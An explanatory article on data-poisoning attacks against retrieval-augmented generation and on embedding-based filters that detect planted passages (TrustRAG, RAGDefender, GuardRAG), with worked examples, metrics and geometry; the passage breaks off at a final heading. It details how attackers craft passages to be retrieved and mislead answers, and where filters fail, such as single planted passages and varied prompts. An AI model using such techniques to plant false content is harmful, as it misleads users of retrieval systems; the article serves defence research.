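# Detecting poisoned passages in retrieval-augmented generation by embedding clustering and outlier tests

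## What is a poisoned passage, and what can an embedding filter see?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using passages that a search step fetches from a document collection, such as Wikipedia articles, news, web pages or a company's internal files. This lets the model use material that is newer or more specialised than its training data, but it also gives anyone who can add a document to the collection some influence over the answers. A poisoned passage is text that someone plants in the collection so that the system will retrieve it for a chosen question and give a false answer.

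Several research groups have built filters to catch such passages after the search step and before the language model reads them. Some of these filters work on embeddings, the vectors of numbers that a neural network uses to represent texts. Some embedding filters remove a suspiciously tight group of passages. Others remove a passage that lies apart from the rest, has a vector of unusual length, or is retrieved for too many questions. Because tight grouping and isolation are opposite signs, a filter based on one can delete passages that a filter based on the other would keep.

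### One question from start to finish

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "What county is Macungie, PA in?" as a case study for its filter. The right answer is Lehigh County, and the attacker wants the system to say Montgomery County.

Before any question arrives, a neural network called an encoder turns every passage in the collection into an embedding. The same encoder, or a companion to it, later turns the question into an embedding. The retriever scores each passage by the similarity between its embedding and the question's, and keeps the k passages with the highest scores as the retrieved set, where k is often five. The system puts these passages and the question into a prompt, and the language model writes an answer. An embedding filter runs after the passages are ranked and before they are put into the prompt.

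Jiao and colleagues fetch ten passages instead of five, to give their filter more to compare. Of the ten for Macungie, five are poisoned and name Montgomery County, one of them with the phrase "contrary to common belief". Four unpoisoned passages name Lehigh County, though two of these describe Lower Macungie Township, a separate municipality. The tenth is a page of apartments for rent.

### Direction and length

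An example with two-dimensional embeddings shows how the ranking works. Suppose the question's embedding is (1, 0), passage A's is (2, 0) and passage B's is (3, 4).

The dot product multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It gives A a score of 1×2 + 0×0 = 2 and B a score of 1×3 + 0×4 = 3. B ranks first because its vector is longer, even though it points well away from the question. The length of a vector is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is 2 for A and 5 for B. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the norms of the question and the passage, so the score depends only on the angle between them. A scores 1, the highest possible value, and B scores 0.6, so A ranks first. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but the arithmetic is the same.

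The choice between the two scores somewhat affects security, because dot-product ranking lets an attacker exploit an embedding's length as well as its direction. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found dot-product ranking more vulnerable than cosine similarity, especially to attackers who know the retriever's internal parameters.

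Many filters first rescale every embedding to length 1 and then measure straight-line distance. For such vectors, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so either measure can be calculated from the other. A cosine of 0.98, which Jiao and colleagues treat as a sign of a near-duplicate, corresponds to a distance of 0.2.

### Two conditions for a working attack

A planted passage works only if the retriever selects it and it then influences the language model's answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) state this as two conditions in *PoisonedRAG*. The retrieval condition is that the passage's embedding is close enough to the question's for the passage to be retrieved. The generation condition is that the passage leads the language model to produce the attacker's answer, which they test by giving the model that passage alone.

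The conditions can conflict, because a copy of the question matches it as closely as any text can but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore build each passage from text that matches the question and text that states the false answer in ordinary prose. In their experiments on Natural Questions, a standard test set, copies of the question alone filled the retrieved set, but the system gave the attacker's answer for only 3% of questions. The false statement alone took just under half of the places and produced the attacker's answer for 69% of questions. Together, the two kinds of text took 96% of the places and succeeded for 97% of questions. But on HotpotQA, another test set, the false statement alone did as well as the combination, apparently because a text about the right people and places was already similar enough to the question.

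This attacker does not need to see the collection or access the language model. A public wiki that anyone can edit, a website that a crawler will visit, or an employee's access to company files would be enough.

The attack's success rate depends a good deal on the language model and the other passages in the collection. Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack on Natural Questions with a different model, GPT-4o-mini, and measured a 62% success rate, compared with 97% in the original paper. When they added more passages with correct answers to the collection, the rate fell to 11%, and to 3% after a larger addition, because true passages made up most of the retrieved set. Attacking a well-documented fact is therefore much harder than attacking one recorded on a single page, and the standard test sets mostly contain facts recorded on a single page.

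The number of planted passages matters too, but one can be enough. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, ran the attack on Natural Questions against a system without defences. With the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, one planted passage per question succeeded for 73% of questions and five succeeded for 98%. With GPT-4o, the figures were 39% and 80%. A single planted passage is therefore a serious threat, and a filter that looks for groups of similar planted passages will miss it because there is no group to find.

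Simple text checks do poorly against poisoned passages. Zou and colleagues found that deleting exact duplicates did not change the attack's success rate. They also tried filtering by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Fluent poisoned passages scored much like ordinary prose, so a threshold strict enough to catch most of them also flagged a large share of clean text. Comparing embeddings makes sense because poisoned passages for one question tend to repeat the same claim in different words, and their embeddings often lie close together.

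### What reaches the filter

An embedding filter takes a short list of vectors as input, one for each retrieved passage and sometimes one for the question. These vectors can differ from the ones the retriever used. Jiao and colleagues, for example, retrieve with one encoder and filter with another.

Some filters also measure shared wording. TrustRAG, Zhou and colleagues' system, computes ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. For some questions, RAGDefender, the filter described in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025), counts how many passages contain the most prominent words of the retrieved set.

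The filter's input does not include whether a passage is true, who wrote it, where it came from or when it entered the collection. Two sentences that differ only in the name of a county can have very similar embeddings, because they give the same kind of fact about the same town.

Jiao and colleagues list the distance from each Macungie passage to its nearest neighbour. The closest pair, at 0.31, consists of two unpoisoned passages that both call Macungie the second oldest borough in Lehigh County. The closest poisoned passages are slightly further apart, at 0.35. The most isolated passage is the apartment listing, at 0.82. A filter that deleted the closest pair would therefore lose two true passages, while one that deleted the most isolated passage would lose a harmless advertisement and keep all five false ones. Either rule may do well on other questions, but the distances alone don't show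 that both fail here.

### Measures and test sets

Most papers report the attack success rate (ASR) as their main result. This is the share of attacked questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer. Answer accuracy is the share for which it gives the correct answer. Most of these papers measure both by substring matching. If the attacker's answer is "Montgomery County", any reply containing those words counts as a successful attack. Zou and colleagues compared this method with their own reading of the replies and found fair agreement. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, substring matching gave an ASR of 97% and human reading gave 92%. Zhang and colleagues use a language model to judge the replies instead.

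Under substring matching, the reply "Lehigh County, not Montgomery County" counts both as correct and as a successful attack. In one of the tests by Jiao and colleagues, GPT-5 has an accuracy of 99% and an ASR of 13%, so at least 12% of the replies contained both answers. Accuracy and ASR can also add up to less than 100%, because a system may decline to answer. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) reports such refusals as a separate abstention rate. *RAGuard* (2026) defines ASR more strictly, counting an attack as successful only if the poisoned passage also ranks above the correct one, so its figures are not comparable with the others.

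ASR and accuracy describe the whole system, language model included. Two further measures describe the filter:

- The detection rate is the share of retrieved poisoned passages that the filter removes.
- The false-positive rate is the share of honest passages that it wrongly removes. Some papers give the complement, the share of honest passages that survive, and call it the clean retention rate.

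For the Macungie question, Jiao and colleagues' filter removed nine of the ten passages and kept only the apartment listing. It removed all five poisoned passages, a detection rate of 100%, but also four of the five clean ones, a false-positive rate of 80%. The language model still answered "Lehigh County", presumably from its training. The ASR and accuracy columns therefore count this question as a complete success, although the filter removed all the evidence for the answer. A low ASR reported without the false-positive rate is weak evidence that a filter can tell poisoned passages from clean ones.

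F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For a filter, precision is the share of removed passages that were poisoned, and recall is the detection rate. In the Macungie case, precision is 5/9, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.71. Zhou and colleagues use F1 in this sense, so a high value favors the defender. In Zou and colleagues' paper, a high F1 favors the attacker because it measures how much of the planted text the retriever picks up.

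Three question-answering test sets recur in this research. Natural Questions has about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. HotpotQA has 5.2 million, also from Wikipedia, and its questions require facts from more than one passage. MS MARCO has 8.8 million passages from web pages found through the Bing search engine. Zou and colleagues and Jiao and colleagues attack only 100 of the thousands of questions in each set. With that sample, a measured ASR of 10% has a sampling error of about six points either way, so gaps of two or three points between filters mean little.

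### How papers count poison

Papers also measure the strength of an attack in different units, so their figures are easy to compare wrongly. Zhou and colleagues express the number of planted passages as a percentage of the number the retriever is meant to return, which is normally five, so "20%" means one planted passage and "80%" means four. The retriever may pick up fewer than were planted.

Kim and colleagues measure the amount of poisoning as a ratio of poisoned to honest passages. Their "4x" setting means 20 poisoned passages to 5 honest ones on Natural Questions, and 8 to 2 on HotpotQA. They assume that the retriever returns every poisoned passage. They give the size of the retrieved set as five, but at 4x the filter estimates 21.4 poisoned passages on average, so it must be sorting about 25.

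Jiao and colleagues count the poisoned passages that actually reach the retrieved set. Their "adv5" means five, in a pool of ten.

The table compares these by the share of poison among the passages the filter has to sort. It assumes that the retriever returns everything the attacker planted, and it uses the Natural Questions figures for the ratios.

| Source | Label | Poisoned | Honest | Share poisoned |
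|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 20% | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 80% | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Kim and colleagues | 1x | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Kim and colleagues | 4x | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| Jiao and colleagues | adv3 | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| Jiao and colleagues | adv5 | 5 | 5 | 50% |

Two retrieved sets with the same share of poisoned passages can pose different problems for a filter. The "80%" setting has one honest passage among five, while "4x" has five among 25 and so gives the filter far more distances to work from. The share can also change without any action by the attacker. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) keeps the number of poisoned passages at five and enlarges the retrieved set from 5 to 10 to 20, which lowers the share from 100% to 50% to 25%.

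Some papers instead report poisoned passages as a share of the whole collection. In *CamoDocs* (2026), the attacker plants ten passages for each of 100 questions, and these 1,000 passages make up about 0.019% of HotpotQA's collection. That figure shows how little an attacker has to write, but it doesn't describe the filter's task, because the filter handles only the passages the retriever returns.

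The share of poisoned passages matters most for outlier filters, which remove passages that lie far from the bulk of the others. These filters need fewer than half of the retrieved passages to be poisoned. Otherwise the poisoned passages may form the bulk, and the filter removes the clean ones. In the table, only "20%" and "adv3" meet this requirement. The original attack by Zou and colleagues is even further from meeting it. Its five planted passages compete for five places and take 4.8 of them on average on Natural Questions, which leaves almost no clean text for a filter to compare them with.

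## Why do poisoned passages written for one question lie close together?

Filters that look for a tight group work only if poisoned passages for the same question have similar embeddings. In published tests, they usually do. It is less clear whether a working attack has to produce similar passages or whether the similarity comes from how researchers wrote the passages they tested.

### The measurements

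On MS MARCO, Kim and colleagues found a mean cosine similarity of 0.976 among poisoned passages and 0.309 among honest ones. They don't report the sample size, the spread, or which of their three attacks produced the poisoned passages. A mean of 0.976 is just below the 0.98 threshold for near-duplicates, so many of the poisoned passages were probably near-copies of one another.

Jiao and colleagues give more detail. They ran three attacks on 100 questions from each of three test sets, which makes 900 cases:

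- The original attack uses the passages that Zou and colleagues released.
- The white-box version assumes that the attacker knows the retriever's parameters. It starts from the question and a released passage, then swaps words to raise the retriever's score.
- PoisonCraft joins a fixed template, some frequent keywords, and a short string of text optimised to pull the embedding towards the question.

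In 896 of the 900 cases, the poisoned passages were closer on average to each other than to the honest passages. In 862 cases, a standard clustering procedure put all the retrieved poisoned passages in one cluster. The table gives the average distances between embeddings of length 1.

| Attack | Test set | Poisoned to poisoned | Honest to honest | Poisoned to honest | All poison in one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
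| Original | Natural Questions | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 100% |
| Original | HotpotQA | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 100% |
| Original | MS MARCO | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 90% |
| White-box | Natural Questions | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 96% |
| White-box | HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 94% |
| White-box | MS MARCO | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 82% |
| PoisonCraft | Natural Questions | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 100% |
| PoisonCraft | HotpotQA | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 100% |
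| PoisonCraft | MS MARCO | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 100% |

For the original attack on MS MARCO, these distances correspond to cosines of roughly 0.93 among poisoned passages and 0.77 among honest ones. Kim and colleagues reported 0.309 for honest passages on the same test set. The two studies use different encoders, and some encoders give almost any two texts a high cosine. A cosine of 0.8 can therefore be unusually high for one encoder and ordinary for another, so cosines are safe to compare only when they come from the same encoder.

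Of the three test sets, MS MARCO fits this pattern least well. All four exceptions to the 896 come from it, as do 28 of the 38 cases in which the poisoned passages did not fall into one cluster. In the original attack, its poisoned passages are closer to the honest ones (0.60) than the honest ones are to each other (0.68). One would expect this if the honest passages are scattered around the question and the poisoned ones sit near the middle.

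Neither count shows that the poisoned passages are separate from the honest ones. The 896 comes from comparing poisoned pairs with mixed pairs, so it doesn't measure how close the honest passages are to each other. The 862 includes clusters that also contain honest passages, as with the Macungie question.

Zhou and colleagues plot the retrieved passages for one example from Natural Questions, with one to five of them poisoned. A single poisoned passage lies among the clean ones, but when there are more than two, the poisoned passages form a distinct group. The plot illustrates the pattern but adds little evidence, since it shows only one example, which they chose as representative.

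### Four things the passages share

The poisoned passages for one question are usually alike in several ways at once:

- They are all close to the same question, as the retrieval condition requires.
- They all state the same false answer.
- One language model wrote them all from the same prompt.
- They often contain the question itself, copied word for word.

An attacker who wants several passages to support one false answer has to keep each passage close to the question and include that answer. Reusing a prompt and pasting the question into each passage are optional steps that save effort. If they cause most of the clustering, an attacker can remove most of it with a little more work.

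### Does being retrieved force passages together?

The most natural explanation is that the passages all lie close to the question. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) plots the embeddings for 100 questions, and the poisoned passages often lie right beside the question they target. If five passages are all near the same question, it seems they must also be near each other, and we can calculate exactly how near.

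Let q be the question's embedding and v₁, …, vₙ the embeddings of n poisoned passages, all scaled to length 1. Suppose that each passage has the same cosine c with the question. Each vᵢ then splits into a part along q and a part wᵢ at right angles to q:

vᵢ = c·q + wᵢ

Because vᵢ has length 1, Pythagoras' theorem gives wᵢ a squared length of 1 − c². The dot product of two passages is their cosine, and the cross terms vanish because q is at right angles to every wᵢ:

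vᵢ · vⱼ = c² + wᵢ · wⱼ

The c² comes from being close to the question, and the attacker is stuck with it. The attacker can still choose the directions of the w's, and the passages spread out most when the products wᵢ · wⱼ are as negative as possible. They can't all be very negative, because the squared length of the sum w₁ + … + wₙ cannot fall below zero. Written out, that condition is:

n(1 − c²) + 2 × (the sum of wᵢ · wⱼ over all pairs) ≥ 0

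There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the average of wᵢ · wⱼ is at least −(1 − c²)/(n − 1). Adding back c² gives the floor:

mean pairwise cosine ≥ c² − (1 − c²)/(n − 1)

The passages reach this floor when the w's sum to zero, as they do when the passages are spaced evenly around the question. With c = 0.8 and n = 5, the floor is 0.64 − 0.36/4 = 0.55. Each passage is about 37 degrees from the question, and any two passages can be about 57 degrees apart.

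| Cosine of each passage with the question | Floor for 2 passages | Floor for 5 passages | Floor for 20 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.28 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The last row shows that retrieval alone could explain Kim and colleagues' mean of 0.976 only if each passage had a cosine of about 0.99 with the question. Such a passage would be little more than a copy of the question. But a poisoned passage only has to score higher than the clean passages that would otherwise be retrieved. In Kim and colleagues' worked example, about the capital of France, the poisoned passages have cosines of 0.65 to 0.69 with the question and the clean one has 0.60.

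The honest passages in Jiao and colleagues' data also suggest that being retrieved for the same question is not enough to make passages lie close together. The retriever selected them for the same questions as the poisoned passages, but they are much further apart. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee that poisoned passages form dense clusters, and the floor shows that the retrieval condition alone cannot provide one.

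### How much of this room can real text use?

The floor is a limit on vectors, but an attacker can only produce those vectors by writing sentences. There are at least two reasons why real passages may not get near the floor.

One is that the passages share more than their closeness to the question. Suppose stating the same false answer gives every embedding an extra component of size a in the same direction, at right angles to q. The same derivation applies with c² + a² in place of c². If c = 0.8 and a = 0.4, the floor rises from 0.55 to 0.80 − 0.20/4 = 0.75. The 0.4 is made up, but passages that make the same claim about the same person or place seem likely to share some component of this kind.

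The other reason is that some encoders give even unrelated texts fairly high cosine similarities. With such an encoder, no choice of words will spread five relevant passages as widely as the formula allows.

Still, the cosines between real poisoned passages can be far below 0.976. In slides for a talk, Kim and colleagues report cosines of only 0.28 to 0.33 between three of the poisoned passages about France, which name Marseille, Strasbourg and Toulouse as the capital. For three passages this close to the question, the floor is a little under 0.2. The slides do not name the encoder, so the two sets of figures may come from different encoders, and the passages are unusual in giving three different false answers. Jiao and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They had an attacker choose passages that were spread out, and at least three of them still reached the top ten for 93% of questions.

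The floor also applies separately to each encoder. If the filter and the retriever use different encoders, the same passages could have a lower c under the filter's encoder, which would allow them to lie farther apart.

### How researchers wrote the test passages

In the original attack, a language model writes several passages from one prompt containing the question and the false answer, so the passages differ mostly because of randomness in the model's sampling. Jiao and colleagues print the five passages for a HotpotQA question about what the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel was voted to be in 1992. All five begin with "In 1992", mention the father and the federation that held the vote, give the answer as "World's Best Defender", and contain almost nothing else. The honest passage with the right answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper", is a short biography of the father that also covers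 his birth, his years at Manchester United and the trophies he won. Each poisoned passage is between 0.32 and 0.36 from its nearest neighbour, while no other passage in the set has a neighbour closer than 0.61.

Clean passages retrieved for a question differ partly because they weren't written to answer it. A biography and a page about an award may both be relevant but have different subjects, while five poisoned passages written for that question all have the same one.

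Zhou and colleagues also attribute the closeness to the shared writing process, and they argue that optimising passages towards the question brings them even closer together. Jiao and colleagues' distances don't fit the claim about optimisation well. The white-box passages, which the attacker optimised towards the question, are farther apart than the plain ones (0.49 to 0.52, against 0.35 to 0.38). Optimisation may swap different words into each passage and so make them less alike. The passages could also be closer together in the retriever's own embeddings, since Jiao and colleagues measured the distances with another encoder. PoisonCraft's passages are optimised too and are the closest together, but they share a fixed template. Across the three attacks, the amount of shared text explains the distances better than optimisation does.

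An experiment by Zhou and colleagues helps to separate the shared prompt from the copied question. On HotpotQA, they planted five passages per question and measured the share of poison in the retrieved set before and after their clustering step:

| How they wrote the passages | Before clustering | After clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, question copied in | 100% | 0% |
| Same prompt, question left out | 98.6% | 1% |
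| Varied prompts | 87.6% | 50% |

Leaving out the question made almost no difference, while varying the prompts let much of the poison through. This suggests that the shared prompt matters much more than the copied question. The evidence is indirect, because the clustering step also checks for shared wording, which varied prompts would reduce too. The results on the other two test sets are harder to interpret because leaving out the question there also cut the share of poison in the retrieved set to less than half, so there were fewer poisoned passages to form a group.

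Geometry might explain why a copied question matters so little. Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, added unrelated text, such as invented personal data, after medical questions. The retriever usually still ranked the result among the top two passages for the question. They argue that when the added text's embedding is nearly at right angles to the question's, adding the text shifts the combined embedding at right angles to the question, so the dot product with the question hardly changes. In the notation above, the copied question keeps c high and the added text determines w. The embeddings of passages that open with the same question can therefore still point in different directions if the rest of the text differs enough. This stops working when the question is long and the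 added text is short, because c is then close to 1 and the floor is high.

The effect of the shared false answer is the hardest to judge. The Macungie passages fell into one cluster although they named two different counties, which suggests that changing the answer changes an embedding only slightly. The three passages about France have different answers and low cosine similarities, but without knowing the encoder, we can't tell how much the answers contribute to those low values. A proper test would change only the answer and keep the model and prompt fixed, but neither Kim and colleagues nor Jiao and colleagues report one.

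The choice of model and subject can also change how detectable the passages are. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) reports that a perplexity threshold missed all the passages that Zou and colleagues released for Natural Questions, with or without the copied question. The same threshold missed only 6% of new passages generated from the same template for a medical collection. Embedding similarity is a different signal from perplexity, but a figure like 0.976 also describes one batch of generated passages and could be quite different for another.

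## How do clustering filters pick out the suspicious group?

A clustering filter divides the retrieved passages into groups, then chooses which group to delete, if any. Published filters use standard methods to divide the passages and differ mainly in how they choose. Choosing is harder because unpoisoned passages can form groups too, and some clustering methods return groups even when the passages have no natural ones.

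### Two ways to form groups

K-means takes the number of groups as an input. It picks that many starting centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its points. It repeats the last two steps until no point changes group.

A simple example is splitting the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10 into two groups, with starting centres at 1 and 2. In the first round, 1 stays alone and the other three numbers join the centre at 2, which moves to their average, 7. In the second round, 2 is closer to 1 than to 7, so it joins 1's group. The centres move to 1.5 and 9.5, and nothing changes after that. Embeddings have many more coordinates, but the steps are the same.

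When set to find two groups, K-means returns two groups even if the data has no natural gap. Given the evenly spaced numbers 1, 4, 7 and 10, it can put 1 and 4 in one group and 7 and 10 in the other.

Hierarchical agglomerative clustering starts with every point in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. In the "average linkage" version, the distance between two groups is the average distance over all pairs with one point from each. Merging stops at a chosen number of groups, or when the closest remaining groups are further apart than a chosen threshold.

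With the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10, this method merges 1 with 2 and 9 with 10, each at a distance of 1. The two pairs are 8 apart on average, so any threshold between 1 and 8 leaves two groups. With 1, 4, 7 and 10, neighbours are 3 apart, so a threshold of 2 leaves four separate points. A filter that uses a threshold can therefore return no group, which is the right result for most questions that nobody has attacked.

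Kim and colleagues prefer hierarchical clustering because k-means works best when groups are round and of similar size. A retrieved set may instead contain a dense group of poisoned passages near legitimate ones that are more spread out.

### TrustRAG: two groups and a check on wording

TrustRAG embeds the retrieved passages, splits them into two groups with K-means, and treats the group whose members are more alike as suspicious. Always deleting that group would remove clean passages from every unpoisoned set, so Zhou and colleagues add a check on shared wording, with a cosine threshold of 0.85 and a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.25.

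They describe the rule in words and list the thresholds separately, without a formula that joins the two. The most natural reading has three steps:

1. Split the retrieved passages into two groups with K-means.
2. Find the group with the higher average cosine similarity between its members.
3. Delete that group if its average cosine is above 0.85 and its average ROUGE-L score is above 0.25. Otherwise keep everything.

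One of their experiments leaves some doubt about the role of the cosine threshold. When they switched off the wording check, the filter deleted about half of the passages in unpoisoned sets, as one would expect if it always deleted one of its two groups. So the cosine threshold may only operate as part of the wording check, or it may seldom prevent a deletion by itself.

A cosine similarity of 0.85 corresponds to a distance of about 0.55, which is between the average distances Jiao and colleagues measured for poisoned pairs and honest pairs. A different encoder could need a different threshold.

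If the longest word sequence that two texts share, with gaps allowed, has L words, and the texts have a and b words, the usual version of the score is:

ROUGE-L = 2L / (a + b)

Two of the poisoned passages about Peter Schmeichel's award have 24 words each and share a sequence of 18, so they score 36/48, or 0.75. Two of the Macungie passages score much lower. They have 28 and 27 words and share only seven in order ("of", "Pennsylvania", "of", "is", "nestled", "Montgomery" and "County"), so they score 14/55, or about 0.255, which only just passes the threshold. Both sets came from the same attack, so the margin by which an attack's passages pass the wording check can vary widely between questions.

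The check is mainly for retrieved sets with a single poisoned passage. K-means often groups that passage with honest ones, and deleting the group would remove good evidence. A poisoned passage and an honest one usually share little wording, so the group scores low and the filter keeps it. Zhou and colleagues deliberately let the poisoned passage through to TrustRAG's second stage. There, the language model writes down information from its training about the question, compares this with the remaining passages, discards those that conflict or look irrelevant, and answers from the source it rates as more reliable.

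### RAGDefender: estimate the number, then choose the passages

RAGDefender first estimates how many of the retrieved passages are poisoned, then chooses which ones to delete. It makes the estimate with a one-step rule for questions that need one fact and a multi-step rule for questions that need several. In their tests, Kim and colleagues apply the one-step rule to Natural Questions and MS MARCO and the multi-step rule to HotpotQA. A live system would have to sort incoming questions into the two types itself.

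For a one-step question, hierarchical clustering divides the n retrieved passages into exactly two groups. Let n_min be the size of the smaller group. The poisoned passages could be either group, and embeddings alone don't show which, so the filter looks at vocabulary. It uses TF-IDF, a standard score that is high for a word that appears often in a passage but in few of the others. The filter takes the five words with the highest scores and counts the passages that contain at least three of them. Call this count N_key. The estimated number of poisoned passages, N_adv, is then:

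- N_adv = n_min, if N_key is at most n/2
- N_adv = n − n_min, if N_key is more than n/2

Kim and colleagues reason that poisoned passages have to repeat certain keywords to work, so if most of the passages contain those keywords, most are probably poisoned and the larger group is the poisoned one. This reasoning is weak because clean passages about the same town or film also repeat keywords.

The rule also cannot classify a set as clean. Clustering into two groups puts at least one passage in each, so N_adv is always at least 1 and the filter always deletes at least one passage.

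For multi-step questions, Kim and colleagues expect honest passages to be about different subjects, so that they scatter and don't form a usable group. The filter therefore skips clustering and computes two numbers for each passage: the mean and the median of its cosine similarities to all the other passages. It counts a passage as poisoned if both of these hold:

- Its mean is above the average of all the means.
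- Its median is above the median of all the medians.

N_adv is the number of passages that pass both tests. The idea is that poisoned passages are close to many others, which raises both numbers.

With the median test, N_adv can never be more than half of the retrieved set, because at most half of a list of numbers can lie above its median. Kim and colleagues don't discuss this limitation. In their 4x setting on HotpotQA, with eight poisoned passages and two clean ones, the rule as written can count at most five passages as poisoned. At least three poisoned passages would then remain, enough to outnumber the clean ones.

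The median test also has trouble when the poisoned passages are in the minority. If three of seven passages are poisoned, each poisoned passage has two poisoned neighbours and four clean ones. Its median similarity then comes from the clean neighbours, so it doesn't depend on how similar the poisoned passages are to each other.

Once it has an estimate, the filter ranks all pairs of passages by cosine similarity and keeps the top N_pairs:

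N_pairs = max(1, N_adv × (N_adv − 1) / 2)

This is the number of pairs that N_adv passages can form among themselves. If the estimate is right and the poisoned passages are the closest to one another, the top pairs are exactly the poisoned pairs. Each passage i then gets a score that adds up its similarities in the pairs where it appears:

fᵢ = sum of sign(sim) × |sim|^p over the top pairs containing i

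Here sim is the cosine similarity of the pair, and Kim and colleagues set p to 2. Squaring gives more weight to very close pairs, and the sign factor keeps negative similarities negative. The filter deletes the N_adv passages with the highest scores.

The first stage passes on only an estimate of how many passages are poisoned, and the second stage's ranking determines which ones the filter deletes. The second stage can therefore correct some clustering mistakes. If clustering groups one clean passage with the poisoned ones, the estimate is one too high, but the poisoned passages still rank first, so the filter deletes them and only one clean passage.

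### GuardRAG: let the gaps set the threshold

Jiao and colleagues use hierarchical clustering with a distance threshold that they recalculate for every question. GuardRAG, their filter, works as follows:

1. Fetch ten passages instead of the usual five.
2. Where two passages have a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more, keep only the one the retriever ranked higher.
3. Find the distance from each remaining passage to its nearest neighbour.
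4. Sort these distances, find the largest gap between consecutive values, and set the threshold at the middle of that gap.
5. If the threshold is above 0.702, replace it with zero.
6. Cluster the passages with average linkage and stop merging at the threshold.
7. Among groups of three or more passages, delete the one with the highest suspicion score. If there is no such group, keep everything.

Step 4 assumes that poisoned passages have very close neighbours and clean passages don't, so the sorted distances should jump between the two groups. But even a clean set has a largest gap in its sorted distances, so step 5 and the minimum size in step 7 are there to prevent needless deletions. With a threshold of zero, no passages merge and the filter deletes no group.

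The suspicion score multiplies three quantities:

score = relevance × size × compactness

Relevance is the cosine between the question and the group's centre, which is the average of its embeddings. Size is log(m + 1) for a group of m passages. Compactness is 1/σ, where σ is the average distance from the passages to the centre. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.)

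Compactness usually affects the score most. For m passages with the same pairwise cosine c, σ is the square root of (m − 1)(1 − c)/m. Three passages at a cosine of 0.95 have a compactness of about 5.5, and six passages at 0.80 have about 2.4. The larger group's size factor is only 40% higher, so at equal relevance the group of three scores nearly 60% higher. The filter could therefore delete three honest passages that closely agree and leave a larger but looser poisoned group in place, because it deletes only one group per question.

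### A worked example

Suppose a retrieved set has three poisoned passages and four clean ones. Each pair of poisoned passages has a cosine similarity of 0.95, or a distance of √(2 − 2 × 0.95) = 0.316. Each clean passage has a cosine similarity of 0.60 with its nearest neighbour, or a distance of 0.894.

No pair reaches 0.98, so all seven passages go on to the next step. The sorted nearest-neighbour distances are:

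0.316, 0.316, 0.316, 0.894, 0.894, 0.894, 0.894

The only gap is between 0.316 and 0.894. Its midpoint, 0.605, is below 0.702, so the threshold does not change. Clustering merges the three poisoned passages at 0.316 and then stops, because every other distance is at least 0.894.

Only one group has three members, so its score doesn't affect the result, but it illustrates the calculation. If each poisoned passage has a cosine of 0.8 with the question, the group's relevance is 0.81. Its size factor, using natural logarithms, is log 4 = 1.39, and its compactness is 5.5. The score is the product of these three numbers, about 6.2. The filter deletes the three poisoned passages and keeps the four honest ones.

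If one poisoned passage is removed, the threshold is still 0.605 and the two remaining poisoned passages still merge. But a group of two is below the minimum size, so the filter deletes nothing and both passages reach the language model.

If an attacker plants three exact copies of one poisoned passage, one copy also gets through. Step 2 deletes the other two before clustering begins. The remaining copy has no close neighbour, so the later steps don't mark it as suspicious. Deduplication weakens the attack, but a single planted passage often succeeds by itself.

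### Two real cases

The Schmeichel question from HotpotQA follows the pattern of the worked example. The largest gap in the sorted distances, from 0.362 to 0.611, separates the poisoned passages from the rest. The threshold is 0.486, the filter deletes exactly the five poisoned passages, and the model gives the right answer.

For the Macungie question, the sorted distances are:

0.311, 0.311, 0.348, 0.348, 0.361, 0.361, 0.413, 0.533, 0.572, 0.822

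There is no jump between poisoned and honest passages here, because the closest pair is two honest passages. The largest gap is between 0.572 and 0.822, and the 0.822 belongs to the apartment listing, an irrelevant advertisement. The threshold is therefore the midpoint of that gap, 0.697, which is high enough for the other nine passages to merge into one group.

A small change in an irrelevant passage can also switch the filter from deleting nearly everything to deleting nothing. If the apartment listing had been at 0.84 instead of 0.82, the threshold would have been 0.706, which is above the limit, so the filter would have kept all ten passages, including the five poisoned ones.

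Jiao and colleagues calibrated the limit of 0.702 on clean text. They took 300 questions, 100 from each test set and none used in the main tests, and fetched ten clean passages for each. The average distance between passages for the same question was 0.877, which they multiplied by 0.8 to be cautious. But in their attack tests, the average distance between clean passages was 0.65 to 0.68, perhaps because those passages ranked higher and had more in common. Multiplying 0.67 by 0.8 would give a limit of about 0.54. With that limit, the filter would still handle the Schmeichel question correctly, but it would delete nothing in the worked example or the Macungie case.

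### The same passages in all three filters

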